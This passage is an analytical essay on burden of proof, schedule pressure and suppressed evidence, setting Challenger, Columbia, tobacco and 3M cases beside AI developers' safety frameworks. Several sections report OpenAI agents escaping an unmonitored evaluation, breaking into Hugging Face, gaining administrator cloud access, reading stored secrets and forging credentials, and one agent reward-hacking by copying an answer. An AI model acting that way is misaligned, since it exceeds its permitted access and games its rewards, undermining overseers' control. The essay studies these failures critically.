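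The calculation shows how sensible people could have disagreed. Before the accident, NASA's management put the chance of a fatal accident at 1 in 100,000. If that were right, a delay could reduce the risk by at most that much, and a $10 million delay would be worthwhile only if it might prevent a loss of more than $1 trillion. To a manager who believed this, the engineers' request must have seemed far out of proportion to the danger. The 1 in 100,000 estimate was therefore the figure that most needed defending, but nobody asked NASA's managers to defend it on January 27.

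### Columbia and the cigarette makers

NASA made the same demand of its engineers 17 years later. In January 2003 a piece of foam struck Columbia's left wing during launch. Engineers assessing the damage wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers wanted them to show first that the pictures were mandatory. The engineers couldn't, because they needed the pictures to find out how bad the damage was. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded later that year that these engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, when the usual requirement is to prove it safe.

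The Columbia engineers were arguably in a worse position than Boisjoly. He lacked data that nobody had yet collected, while they knew what evidence they needed but had to convince managers of the danger before they could get it. A tester at an AI developer could face the same problem if managers want proof of a danger before they will pay for the longer evaluation that might reveal it.

Tobacco companies made the demand for proof in public. In January 1954 the main American cigarette makers published *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* in newspapers across the country, denying that there was any proof that smoking caused lung cancer. The industry repeated versions of this claim for decades. In 1969 an internal paper at Brown & Williamson described doubt as the company's product. The companies could go on selling cigarettes without winning the scientific argument, as long as it appeared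 unsettled.

This was not strictly a reversal, because cigarettes had never had to pass a safety review. The burden had always been on the critics, and the companies worked to keep it there and to raise the amount of evidence that would count as proof. Another difference is that Lund seems to have been sincerely confused about what he had to show, whereas the phrase about doubt describes a strategy. An outsider who hears "it hasn't been proven" can't easily tell confusion from strategy. It helps to ask what evidence the company would accept, and what it would do if it had that evidence.

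### How safety frameworks assign the burden

AI safety staff should be able to tell from the developer's safety framework whether they have to prove a danger before the company must act on it. Some rules require extra safeguards unless the developer can rule out a danger, while others require them only once the developer has found that the danger exists. If a tester's results on biological weapons are ambiguous, the company has to add the safeguards under the first kind of rule but can release the model without them under the second.

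Anthropic's framework has contained both kinds. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from October 2024 the company required "an affirmative case" that a model was far enough below each danger threshold. If staff couldn't make that case, Anthropic was to treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it turned on a stricter set of protections, called ASL-3, against misuse and theft of the model. It had not established that the model could seriously help someone make chemical or biological weapons, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. This is close to the opposite of the Challenger decision, since the company took the precaution even though the evidence was inconclusive. The precaution was relatively easy to take, though, because Anthropic had been preparing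 the safeguards for some time and could still release the model.

Ruling out dangers became harder as the models improved. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". As it had promised, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model without waiting for the threshold to be crossed.

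Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole framework. The new version still asks for a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely, but now as a recommendation to the entire industry. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research centre, notes that the company had previously presented some of these recommendations as commitments it would keep on its own. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes the company as "abandoning" a unilateral commitment.

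Anthropic argues that pausing alone could backfire. If one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet but thinks it is likely enough to prepare for.

Under the delay rule, this argument is about how much waiting reduces risk. A shuttle's risk falls when it waits for warmer weather, but when one AI developer waits, the overall risk may hardly fall if a competitor releases a similar model a month later, and if Anthropic is right it could even rise. This is a serious argument, and nothing in the Challenger case answers it. But it depends on a prediction about competitors that can also be wrong, so it matters who has to prove the prediction.

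Under Anthropic's current rules, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants a delay. Anthropic promises to hold back a highly capable model until it has a strong argument for safety, but only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model. It also promises to match its competitors' precautions, delaying if necessary, but only if it has "strong evidence" that all relevant competitors can make strong arguments for the safety of their own models. Neither promise applies if the evidence about competitors is inconclusive, and Anthropic expects that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell.

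The company can still pause in other circumstances and says it would strongly consider doing so. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on a comparison with competitors, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must both explicitly approve the risk report. These checks are real, but a researcher who wants to invoke a binding promise to delay now needs to know a lot about other companies' unreleased models. That is an odd requirement for someone whose expertise is in testing their own company's model.

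OpenAI's clause about competitors, in place since April 2025, instead puts the burden of proof on the people who want to loosen the rules. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, but only after it rigorously confirms that the situation has changed, publicly acknowledges the adjustment, and concludes that the overall risk of severe harm won't rise meaningfully. The protection is weaker because OpenAI itself decides whether these conditions are met, but a tester could at least point to a missing step.

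Under its main thresholds, OpenAI takes on the burden of showing that its safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risks only after it has concluded that a model has reached the High threshold. A tester's suspicion that the model has reached it may not be enough to trigger that requirement.

In practice, OpenAI has sometimes acted earlier than that. In July 2025 it applied its High safeguards for biology to ChatGPT agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the company had changed some safety practices after determining that Astra "may have reached" the critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI made the designation definite the following month.

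Many frameworks don't settle the matter. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. All 12 scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Companies often used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" where they might have committed to a pause. These scores predate the 2026 revisions and measure what companies have written, not what they do. Still, if a framework doesn't state how much risk is acceptable, a tester can't show that a model exceeds that level.

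Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and they warn that standards could fall together as a result. When a dissenter presents evidence that a model could help someone build a weapon, a manager can reply that a rival's model already does. The dissenter then also has to show that this model adds to the danger, which means comparing the world with and without it.

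### An early warning that was hard to confirm

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how much can depend on which conclusion holds by default. In the July 2026 text, one way to meet the threshold is for the company to "observe or expect" AI progress at double its earlier rate, when it's plausible that AI's own contribution to research is a substantial cause. The word "expect" makes this fairly precautionary, because nobody has to wait for the doubling to show up in the data. But the threshold counts as met only if Anthropic determines that it is, whereas under the 2024 approach staff would have had to make the case that it had not been met.

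METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, assessed the models Anthropic had in mid-July. METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. The next day Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted findings, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that, on her reading, Anthropic had already passed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

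On November 10 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that according to a document dated the day before, the company's newest model had not itself met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner explains that the two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

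If "plausibly crossed" had been enough, Anthropic might have had to declare the threshold met in the summer. The practical difference seems to have been small this time, because crossing the threshold makes an outside review required when the public risk report leaves out important information, and METR was reviewing the August report anyway. The difference could matter much more for a threshold that triggers a delay.

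### If nobody can prove a model safe

The obvious objection to putting the burden of proof on developers is that they can't meet it, because no finite set of tests can show that a model will never help a terrorist or deceive its operators. If it was unfair to ask Boisjoly to prove that the seals would fail, it seems equally unfair to ask a developer to prove that nothing will go wrong. A rule that demanded this would block every release, even of harmless and useful models. Anthropic's experience partly supports the objection, since a requirement to rule out dangers was manageable while models were weak but became harder to apply as they grew capable enough for it to matter.

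But a default doesn't have to demand proof of safety. McDonald asked NASA to stay within the boosters' qualified temperature range, not to prove that they were safe at 26°F. Engineers in other dangerous industries often use a safety case, which Stelling and colleagues define as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. For an AI model, the argument might be that the model can't cause the harm, that other measures would stop it, or that it is unlikely to try.

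Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has roughly this form. One main claim is that severe misalignment (a model having harmful aims its developer did not intend) is "very unlikely" to be present throughout a model's behaviour without Anthropic knowing. Beneath it are narrower claims about earlier models, training methods and test results, some of them only that a problem is "somewhat unlikely". The report also lists ways the argument could fail, for instance if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

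An argument in this form makes an objector's task much easier. A researcher only has to show that one of the supporting claims is weaker than the conclusion requires, rather than predict a catastrophe. The company then has to repair the argument or lower its confidence.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on automated research. It found that a staff survey, an important part of the evidence, was too small and too coarse to provide much evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no", a small example of misplacing the burden of proof. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the release of Claude Opus 4.6, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of any public report that the model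 had automated a key field of research.

The model had been in use for about three months by then, so part of the evidence for its safety came from having released it. That may be tolerable for a model that turns out to be well short of the threshold, but it would be a poor way to check one near or past it. METR could publish its judgement but could not make the release depend on it. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the executive in charge of the policy decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and which arguments are good enough.

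## Release deadlines and faster development

Schedule pressure is the effect of a deadline on how much evidence people gather and how they weigh objections. As the date gets closer, staff run fewer tests, so an objector has less evidence to cite. The same objection also becomes harder to accept, because addressing it now means missing the date. Both effects can occur without anyone giving an order. When Roger Boisjoly began trying to get data on cold rubber in October 1985, the tests would have taken some laboratory time, but by the night of January 27, running them would have meant postponing the Challenger launch.

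### NASA's timetable

NASA had promised to make spaceflight routine. One early plan called for weekly shuttle launches, and by 1985 the goal was still 24 flights a year by 1990. NASA flew nine missions in 1985 and scheduled 15 for 1986. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident thought NASA could not have met that schedule. To get Challenger ready, technicians took 45 of about 300 required parts from other shuttles. Some contract employees worked 72 hours a week or more, and fatigue contributed to a serious liquid-oxygen incident during a launch attempt on January 6, 1986.

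This pace left less time to learn from each flight. NASA held its final readiness review for Challenger on January 15, while the previous shuttle was still in orbit, so nobody could present the problems from that flight. Four days later, inspectors finished examining the previous shuttle's boosters and found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring in one of the joints. This new evidence about the part that worried Thiokol's engineers came too late for the formal review.

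At the planned rate of 24 flights a year, NASA would normally have reviewed each launch while the previous shuttle was still on its mission. NASA held the review about two weeks before launch. With nine evenly spaced flights a year, launches are about 41 days apart, so the review comes almost four weeks after the previous launch. With 24 flights, launches are about 15 days apart, so the review comes about a day after the previous launch.

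The timetable also made an objection look more disruptive. NASA had already delayed Challenger's launch five times, according to The Public's Radio. The latest delay, caused by crosswinds, came only hours before the engineers spoke up. Bob Ebeling remembered Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, blurting out, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?"

Mulloy told the Presidential Commission that the quotation was out of context, since he had been objecting to a new launch rule. He also doubted that the phone line had carried his words, because he had met nobody outside the Florida launch site who had heard them. But Ebeling, who was in Utah, remembered hearing them. In the remark, Mulloy treated a request to wait for warmer weather as if it would make NASA lose the rest of the winter.

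The commission found no sign that anyone outside NASA had pushed for the launch. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) put more weight on pressure that had built up over years. The committee concluded that the drive for 24 flights a year "directly contributed to unsafe launch operations", and said that it, the rest of Congress and the administration had helped create the pressure. It also thought that NASA and Thiokol had known about the joint's problems for long enough to replace it, but had chosen to keep flying during a 27-month repair programme. Nobody suggested grounding the fleet. If the committee is right, schedule pressure had compromised safety mainly through decisions made before the teleconference.

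### What Thiokol stood to lose

Thiokol also had commercial reasons to please NASA, but popular accounts misdescribe one of them, a $10 million penalty in its contract. According to *Changes to the Solid Rocket Motor Contract* (1988), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, NASA could cut Thiokol's fee by $10 million if a mission failed with the loss of the crew or the shuttle and NASA could show that the joint did not meet the contract's specifications. In an account published by the Online Ethics Center, Boisjoly likewise described the $10 million as a penalty for hardware that caused the disaster. The Public's Radio instead describes it as a penalty for a launch delay caused by the boosters.

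GAO mentions no penalty for delay. On GAO's account, Thiokol risked losing the $10 million if there was a disaster, not if it waited, so the case for waiting that night was stronger than it would have been with a penalty for delay. But the possible loss of $10 million was a weak incentive. After the accident, Thiokol accepted a $10 million cut on condition that NASA did not formally hold it responsible, and the maximum fee under the revised contract still rose from $84.4 million to $86 million.

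The House committee found that NASA's contract incentives mostly rewarded meeting cost and schedule targets and did too little for safety. Thiokol may therefore have had financial reasons to avoid delays even without the penalty.

The next contract mattered more. Accounts of Challenger often cite $800 million, which was the estimated value of Thiokol's original contract when NASA awarded it in the 1970s. By the time of the accident, the four parts of the contract that GAO lists were worth about $1.6 billion in total. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA, Thiokol in Contract Talks at Time of Blast*, the two sides were also negotiating an order for 120 more rockets, enough for 60 launches, in talks that began two weeks before the flight. In December, NASA had announced that it would invite competitors to bid for part of the contract after this order.

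A Thiokol spokesman denied that this had influenced the launch decision. He said that no other company was equipped to make the rockets and that a competitor would need at least five years to start taking business away. This is a reasonable defence, because Thiokol was unlikely to lose the contract over a day's delay. But a NASA official told the newspaper that the threat of competition had already helped to bring down Thiokol's price, so the company had some reason to care what its customer thought of it that month. GAO lists "economic duress" among the defences Thiokol might have raised if NASA had taken it to court. None of this establishes that anyone was thinking about the contract during the teleconference.

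### The emails at OpenAI

The closest AI parallel became public in September 2026. Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees warned senior executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, says the executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI then added no security measures. The Times saw the emails, but the claim that no measures followed comes from the employees, who spoke anonymously.

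If this is accurate, executives overruled the two employees in the strict sense, because they answered the objection with a release date, which has no bearing on whether the monitoring was good enough. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident covers signals that staff missed in May and June. Sabin reports that OpenAI concedes some of these could have led to an earlier response "with the benefit of hindsight". The emails are harder to excuse as hindsight, because the employees wrote them before the incident.

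The employees may not have predicted the attack. The published reports don't identify which tests they meant or what monitoring they wanted. But OpenAI was not running its monitoring software on the evaluation from which the agents escaped, which is at least the kind of gap the employees had complained about.

It is also unclear how much time the OpenAI employees' request would have taken. Thiokol's engineers wanted NASA to wait, whereas the OpenAI employees, as far as anyone has reported, wanted better monitoring, some of which might have been possible without moving the release date. Managers facing a deadline may treat every request as a request for delay, so it helps an objector to state how long the fix would take.

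*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times report, includes a reply from OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri, who said the company takes every safety report and concern seriously and has dedicated channels for raising them. He acknowledged that its safety work needed to improve faster and said it had slowed some AI research while strengthening protections around research and testing. As summarised, the reply does not directly address the emails. Two employees also told the Times that colleagues had raised concerns about testing for months, and that the company either ignored them or was very slow to act.

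In a counterexample from the same summary, OpenAI held back its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on September 28 because its own researchers had raised safety concerns. This was two months after the Hugging Face attack, when executives could see for themselves what might happen if they ignored a warning. NASA behaved similarly after the Challenger accident. In its rush to meet a May 1986 launch date, it had been preparing to fly a new upper-stage rocket, Centaur, on the shuttle without some safety improvements. After the accident, it set aside more than $75 million for those improvements.

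### Years of warnings about security

Staff had complained about OpenAI's security long before these emails. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report from November, cites five people familiar with the matter. They said some employees raised concerns even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and took them to top leaders and the board. Some left those conversations believing that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

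The employees' main complaint was that too many people had access to too much information. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access could read the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The employees argued that a foreign government could get sensitive information fairly easily. When federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, several former employees said they weren't surprised.

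OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, replied that the company is among the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in security, and that its recent actions showed the programme works. OpenAI also said that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted repositories, and that the shared one does not contain its models' numerical weights. One of Reuters' sources said an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August, after Hugging Face but before the arrest.

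These warnings mostly concern theft and spying rather than dangerous behaviour by models, and people who have left a company may remember its faults more readily than its efforts. But the warnings show that schedule pressure can exist without a specific deadline like the launch Thiokol's engineers tried to stop. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". If a company is always racing its competitors, a security project will set it back whenever it is done.

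Earlier reports also described hurried testing. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into a single week. The company denied cutting corners. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some testers were getting days for work that had once taken months. These reports are now dated, because OpenAI has since replaced the models and rewritten its safety framework. It is still useful to know, though, that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities came to light only after two months, according to someone who had tested the model and spoke to the Financial Times.

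### Four releases during one study

Google released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, 2026. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026) that it was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. That is about one model every 12 days. At that pace, if a tester began an eight-week study on the day a model came out, Google would release about four more models before the study ended.

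| | Days between launches or releases | Further launches or releases during an eight-week study |
|---|---|---|
| NASA in 1985 (9 flights) | 41 | 1 |
| NASA's goal for 1990 (24 flights a year) | 15 | 3 |
| Google in autumn 2026 | 12 | 4 |

Google was therefore releasing models slightly faster than the 24 launches a year that NASA was aiming for when it lost Challenger. Releasing a model is much easier than launching a shuttle, so this doesn't mean that Google was overstretched. But frequent releases can shorten the time that evidence remains useful. NASA flew the same type of joint every time, so what Boisjoly saw after the flight of January 1985 still applied a year later. When an AI tester finishes a careful study, a manager can reply, perhaps correctly, that it describes an old model and that the new one may behave differently.

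This means testers have to choose between testing the newest model quickly and an older one thoroughly. A quick test may miss dangers that take weeks to find, while a thorough one may finish too late to affect the decision.

The models are also improving faster. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. At double the rate, models advance as much during an eight-week study as they used to in sixteen weeks. If a tester finds that a model is a year away from a dangerous capability at the old rate, the developer has about six months before its models reach it.

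The estimate covers well-specified tasks, so it doesn't show that every danger is growing twice as fast. Outsiders will also find the estimate hard to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

Testers can recover some of the lost time by using AI to help write and run automated tests, although a laboratory study with human participants still takes weeks. They can also look for causes that successive models share. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that one of its training runs had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting flaws in their environment. Sabin reports that one agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received the reward. A finding like this is harder to dismiss as out of date, because it applies to any later model that the company trains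 in the same way. Several of Google's recent models belong to the Gemini 4 family, so a finding about one could well hold for the next.

### When speed helps the objector

The most obvious advantage of fast development for dissenters is that they get more chances to object. At one release every 12 days, a company makes about 30 release decisions a year, compared with the nine launch decisions NASA made in 1985. Someone who loses an argument can raise it again within two weeks, and a manager who won't stop one release may agree to a fix in the next.

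But every new chance to object is also a chance to approve. In July 1985, after a second O-ring had eroded on one flight, Mulloy put a formal constraint on further launches. He then waived it six times in a row before Challenger. Each waiver became a precedent for going ahead, and the senior officials responsible for the launch did not know about the waivers. Frequent objections can also gradually damage a good reputation. Staff who object to 10% of harmless decisions will raise about one false alarm in nine flights, but about three in 30 releases.

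More releases don't give staff more chances to object to models that never reach a release decision. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an unreleased research model, and it did its damage during a test. When a company uses its strongest models internally for months, staff have few natural opportunities to object unless the company makes a separate decision about internal use and allows time before it.

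A short delay should also be less of a setback when development is fast. If the Centaur launches had missed their slot in May or early June 1986, NASA would have had to wait a year for the planets to line up again. An AI developer has no such launch window and can release a model on any day it is ready. Under the delay rule, a smaller setback justifies waiting for a smaller reduction in risk. A tester who asks for ten days may be asking for less time than usually passes between two of the company's model releases.

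Competition weakens this argument, because a company that releases a model ten days late may lose its customers to a rival. Ten days is also long enough to repeat a test or switch on a monitor, but not to complete an eight-week study. If the company plans to publish the model's weights, the tester has a much stronger case for the full eight weeks, because the company can't reverse that decision.

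Nobody could call Challenger back after the boosters ignited, but a developer that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off or restrict what it does. Someone who objects to a release can therefore ask for a limited one, with a stated result that would end it. This request is much easier to grant than a cancellation. But the ability to withdraw a model can also work against the objector, because a manager who believes that every release is reversible has less reason to wait for evidence.

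Withdrawing a model does not undo what it has already done. On July 19, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to part of the company's own cloud systems. Sabin reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. In a separate test that day, another internal model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. Stopping the earlier agents would not have removed that material. Withdrawal is even less effective once weights are published, because anyone can copy them and run them elsewhere. Stolen weights create the same problem, which is one reason the complaints about OpenAI's security also matter for model safety.

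Finally, a dissenter's predictions may come true, or fail, sooner when development is faster. In July 1985, Boisjoly warned in a memo that the O-rings could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order", and he was proved right six months later. In late September 2026, OpenAI admitted that new safeguards had failed to stop its latest model from getting onto the internet, and that a search of its records had found earlier unauthorised access that nobody had noticed. Anyone who doubted those safeguards when the company introduced them was soon proved right. If testers write down specific predictions, managers can soon see whose warnings are worth acting on.

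Checking testers' predictions against outcomes works best for failures that are common and visible. If one release in 100 did great harm, a company with 30 releases a year would wait more than three years, on average, for a case. A harm that spreads through copied weights might never appear in the developer's records. For models used internally, the developer holds the records that show whether a prediction came true, so a tester needs access to them to claim credit for a correct prediction.

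### Anthropic's delay

Schedule pressure makes it difficult to delay work for safety, but Anthropic has done so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted this. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, though smaller-scale research continues.

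The delay is good evidence that a leading developer can move its own dates without a disaster forcing it to. The delay probably had a financial cost, since Reuters notes that extra security work could complicate plans by both Anthropic and OpenAI to sell shares to the public. The delay is weaker evidence about dissent, because Amodei's announcement does not show whether safety staff had asked for it or could have got it against the chief executive's wishes.

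The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit research group run by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised that company's approach to safety. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), its median estimate was that delaying training for six weeks at one company would postpone dangerous capabilities worldwide by only 2 to 3 days. One likely reason is that other developers would carry on during the delay, as would Anthropic's own smaller-scale research. The estimate supports Anthropic's argument that pausing alone has limited effect.

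But the estimate leaves out the value of the six weeks inside the company. Security staff can spend them working on systems that will protect the new model's weights, and researchers can fix problems in the training method before using it on another model. They can't test the new model before it exists, so time before training can't replace time before a release.

Anthropic's other measure applies more directly to internal use. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which aims to make later models more capable. This gives safety staff a regular period to object before researchers start using the model to build its successor, when stopping would still interrupt very little. Two weeks is too short for the slow studies, and it corresponds to about four weeks of progress at the earlier rate. Roughly two weeks also passed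 between OpenAI's alert of June 27 and the peak of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents escaped during an evaluation, and staff would run evaluations during the waiting period, so the 14 days will be much safer if someone monitors the tests.

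## Harms that are slow to appear and evidence the company owns

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, in front of television cameras. Film showed smoke and then flame coming from a joint in one of the boosters, and salvage crews recovered burned pieces of the booster from the sea. Within about four months, the Presidential Commission named the joint as the cause. Thiokol's engineers had lost the argument against launching the night before the flight, but after the accident nobody could deny the harm or plausibly blame it on something else.

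Scientists who warn about cigarettes, industrial chemicals or social media seldom get such clear confirmation. They usually worry about latent harm, which appears long after its cause or only as a statistical difference between groups. If they are right, the product may stay on sale for decades before anyone outside the company can tell.

### Time, tracing and ownership

How easily people can observe a harm depends on how long it takes to appear, whether anyone can trace it to its cause, and who holds the measurements. These factors can vary independently. A rash unique to one drug would be easy to trace even if it took 20 years to appear. If an app slightly raised the rate of depression within a month, the harm would be hard to trace because depression has many other causes.

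| Case | Time to appear | Tracing it to the cause | Who held the measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | 73 seconds | Easy, from film and wreckage | NASA and Thiokol before the launch, the public afterwards |
| Nicotine | Months or years for addiction | Possible, but the industry disputed what counted as addiction | Philip Morris, though outsiders could run similar experiments |
| PFOS (3M) | Years to decades | Hard, because almost everyone had it in their blood | 3M |
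| PFOA (DuPont) | Years to decades | Possible by comparing large groups of people | DuPont and 3M, until an outside study began in 2005 |
| Facebook and Instagram | Weeks to years | Hard, because unhappy people may use them more | Meta, for its own experiments and usage records |

A company has little control over how long a harm takes to appear, but it decides who sees its own measurements. Employees at Philip Morris, 3M, DuPont and Meta had useful evidence years before the public did, and their employers owned it.

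### Nicotine and rats at Philip Morris

Philip Morris hired Victor DeNoble in 1980 to help develop a safer cigarette. The company wanted a substitute for nicotine that would have the same rewarding effect on the brain without straining the heart. To judge a substitute, he first needed a good test of nicotine itself. He described the work in *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*, for the US government's lawsuit against the tobacco companies.

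In an experiment with about 18 rats, DeNoble put each rat in a chamber with two levers and ran a tube into one of its veins. One lever delivered a dose of nicotine, and the other did nothing. Earlier researchers had got rats to press for nicotine, but they had used food as encouragement, so it was hard to tell whether nicotine alone kept the rats pressing. DeNoble delivered each dose over 3 to 4 seconds instead of 11 to 13, and his rats pressed the lever without any food. They stopped when he gave them a drug that blocks nicotine's effects in the brain, but carried on when he gave them one that blocks its effects only elsewhere in the body. This showed that they were pressing for nicotine's effects on the brain.

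DeNoble's experiment with rats did not show that nicotine was addictive, and he told senior managers so in memos. The rats worked less hard for nicotine than for cocaine, although rats don't work very hard for alcohol either. In another experiment, he took nicotine away from rats that had been getting it regularly and saw no change in their behaviour. At the time, many scientists regarded withdrawal symptoms as a classic sign of dependence.

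Philip Morris handled the two results differently. In a March 1983 memo, a manager described the absence of withdrawal as "most important for PM and the industry", and DeNoble testified that the withdrawal study was the only one the company encouraged him to publish. The company at first let him submit the lever-pressing paper, which the journal *Psychopharmacology* planned to print in September 1983, but in July managers told him to withdraw it. Also in July, a lawyer for the industry advised Philip Morris that publishing nicotine research "clearly seems ill advised from a litigation point of view", according to *1980 – 1999 Cigarette Marketers Try to Hold On*, an online exhibit by the medical university MUSC. Anyone who read only the studies the company favoured would have been misled about nicotine, even if those studies were all accurate.

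In November 1983 the president of Philip Morris came to watch the rats and asked whether this meant that nicotine was addictive. A company lawyer told DeNoble not to answer. On April 5, 1984, three months after telling him to expand the laboratory, managers ordered him to stop every experiment and kill the animals, saying the work was inconsistent with the industry's position in litigation. When DeNoble returned the following week to open a safe, the equipment and data were gone. He resubmitted the paper in 1986, after changing jobs, but withdrew it when Philip Morris threatened to enforce his confidentiality agreement. No journal had published it by the time he testified.

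The public learned of the study in 1994, when Congressman Henry Waxman released the paper. Philip Morris denied both that its research had found nicotine addictive and that it had suppressed the results, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported. DeNoble's own memos gave the first denial some support. On the charge of suppression, the company noted that some of his nicotine studies had been published but would not comment on this one, according to Deseret News' *Firm forced withdrawal of '83 study on nicotine*. Waxman himself thought the company probably had no legal duty to publish, since it owned the laboratory and employed the researchers.

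In October 1999, 17 years after DeNoble wrote his paper, Philip Morris openly accepted that smoking is addictive. The company could withhold its own evidence, but university scientists could also test nicotine on rats, so the US Surgeon General was able to conclude in 1988, without the paper, that nicotine was addictive.

### Blood tests at 3M

3M came closer to a monopoly on the evidence. In 1997 it asked Kris Hansen to find out whether an outside laboratory had made a mistake. The laboratory had been comparing PFOS levels in the blood of 3M's factory workers with those in Red Cross blood, because the general public should have had none. It kept finding PFOS in the Red Cross blood too.

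Hansen found it too, in every sample she tested. ProPublica's *How 3M executives convinced a scientist* (2024) reports that one of her managers suggested her equipment was contaminated, so she cleaned the whole laboratory. Another had her check the syringes, bags and test tubes. 3M bought three more mass spectrometers, which identify molecules by weight, and sent her to repeat the tests at the manufacturer's premises. By then she had studied blood from hundreds of people at more than a dozen blood banks.

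The managers' doubts were reasonable at first, because a contaminated instrument is an obvious explanation when every sample tests positive. Hansen needed blood without PFOS, and she eventually found it in samples from rural China, where few people used 3M's products. Blood collected before 3M created PFOS also tested negative, while Swedish blood from 1957 and 1971 tested positive. A contaminated instrument could not have produced that pattern. The old samples also suggested when the chemical had entered people's blood, which made 3M's products by far the most likely source.

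Then Hansen learned that 3M had known for about 20 years. Two university scientists, Donald Taves and Warren Guy, had found a fluorine compound in human blood in the 1970s and asked 3M whether it came from Scotchgard, the company's stain repellent. Richard Newmark, a 3M chemist, told Hansen that he had identified the compound as PFOS, and that company lawyers had urged his laboratory not to admit this. Taves and Guy had little money to pursue the question, and both left the field.

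3M had also tested PFOS on animals. A daily dose of 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight killed half the rats, and 4.5 milligrams could kill a monkey within weeks. These doses were vastly higher than the public's intake, so the results didn't show that the levels in people's blood were dangerous. But a 1979 company report called the chemical "certainly more toxic than anticipated" and recommended longer studies.

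To make a full case that a chemical is dangerous, a scientist needs to know how much of it people have absorbed and what it does to them. Hansen measured how much PFOS people had absorbed, but nobody at 3M told her about the animal tests, so she could hardly have warned anyone of the danger. She believed the medical director's assurance that PFOS was harmless and repeated it to her family for about 20 years.

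In early 1999 Hansen presented her results to the chief executive and other senior managers, who asked who had told her to do the research and whom she had informed. She recalls her boss telling her soon afterwards that she could run only the experiments a supervisor requested and should not ask what the results meant. Another scientist took over the PFOS research.

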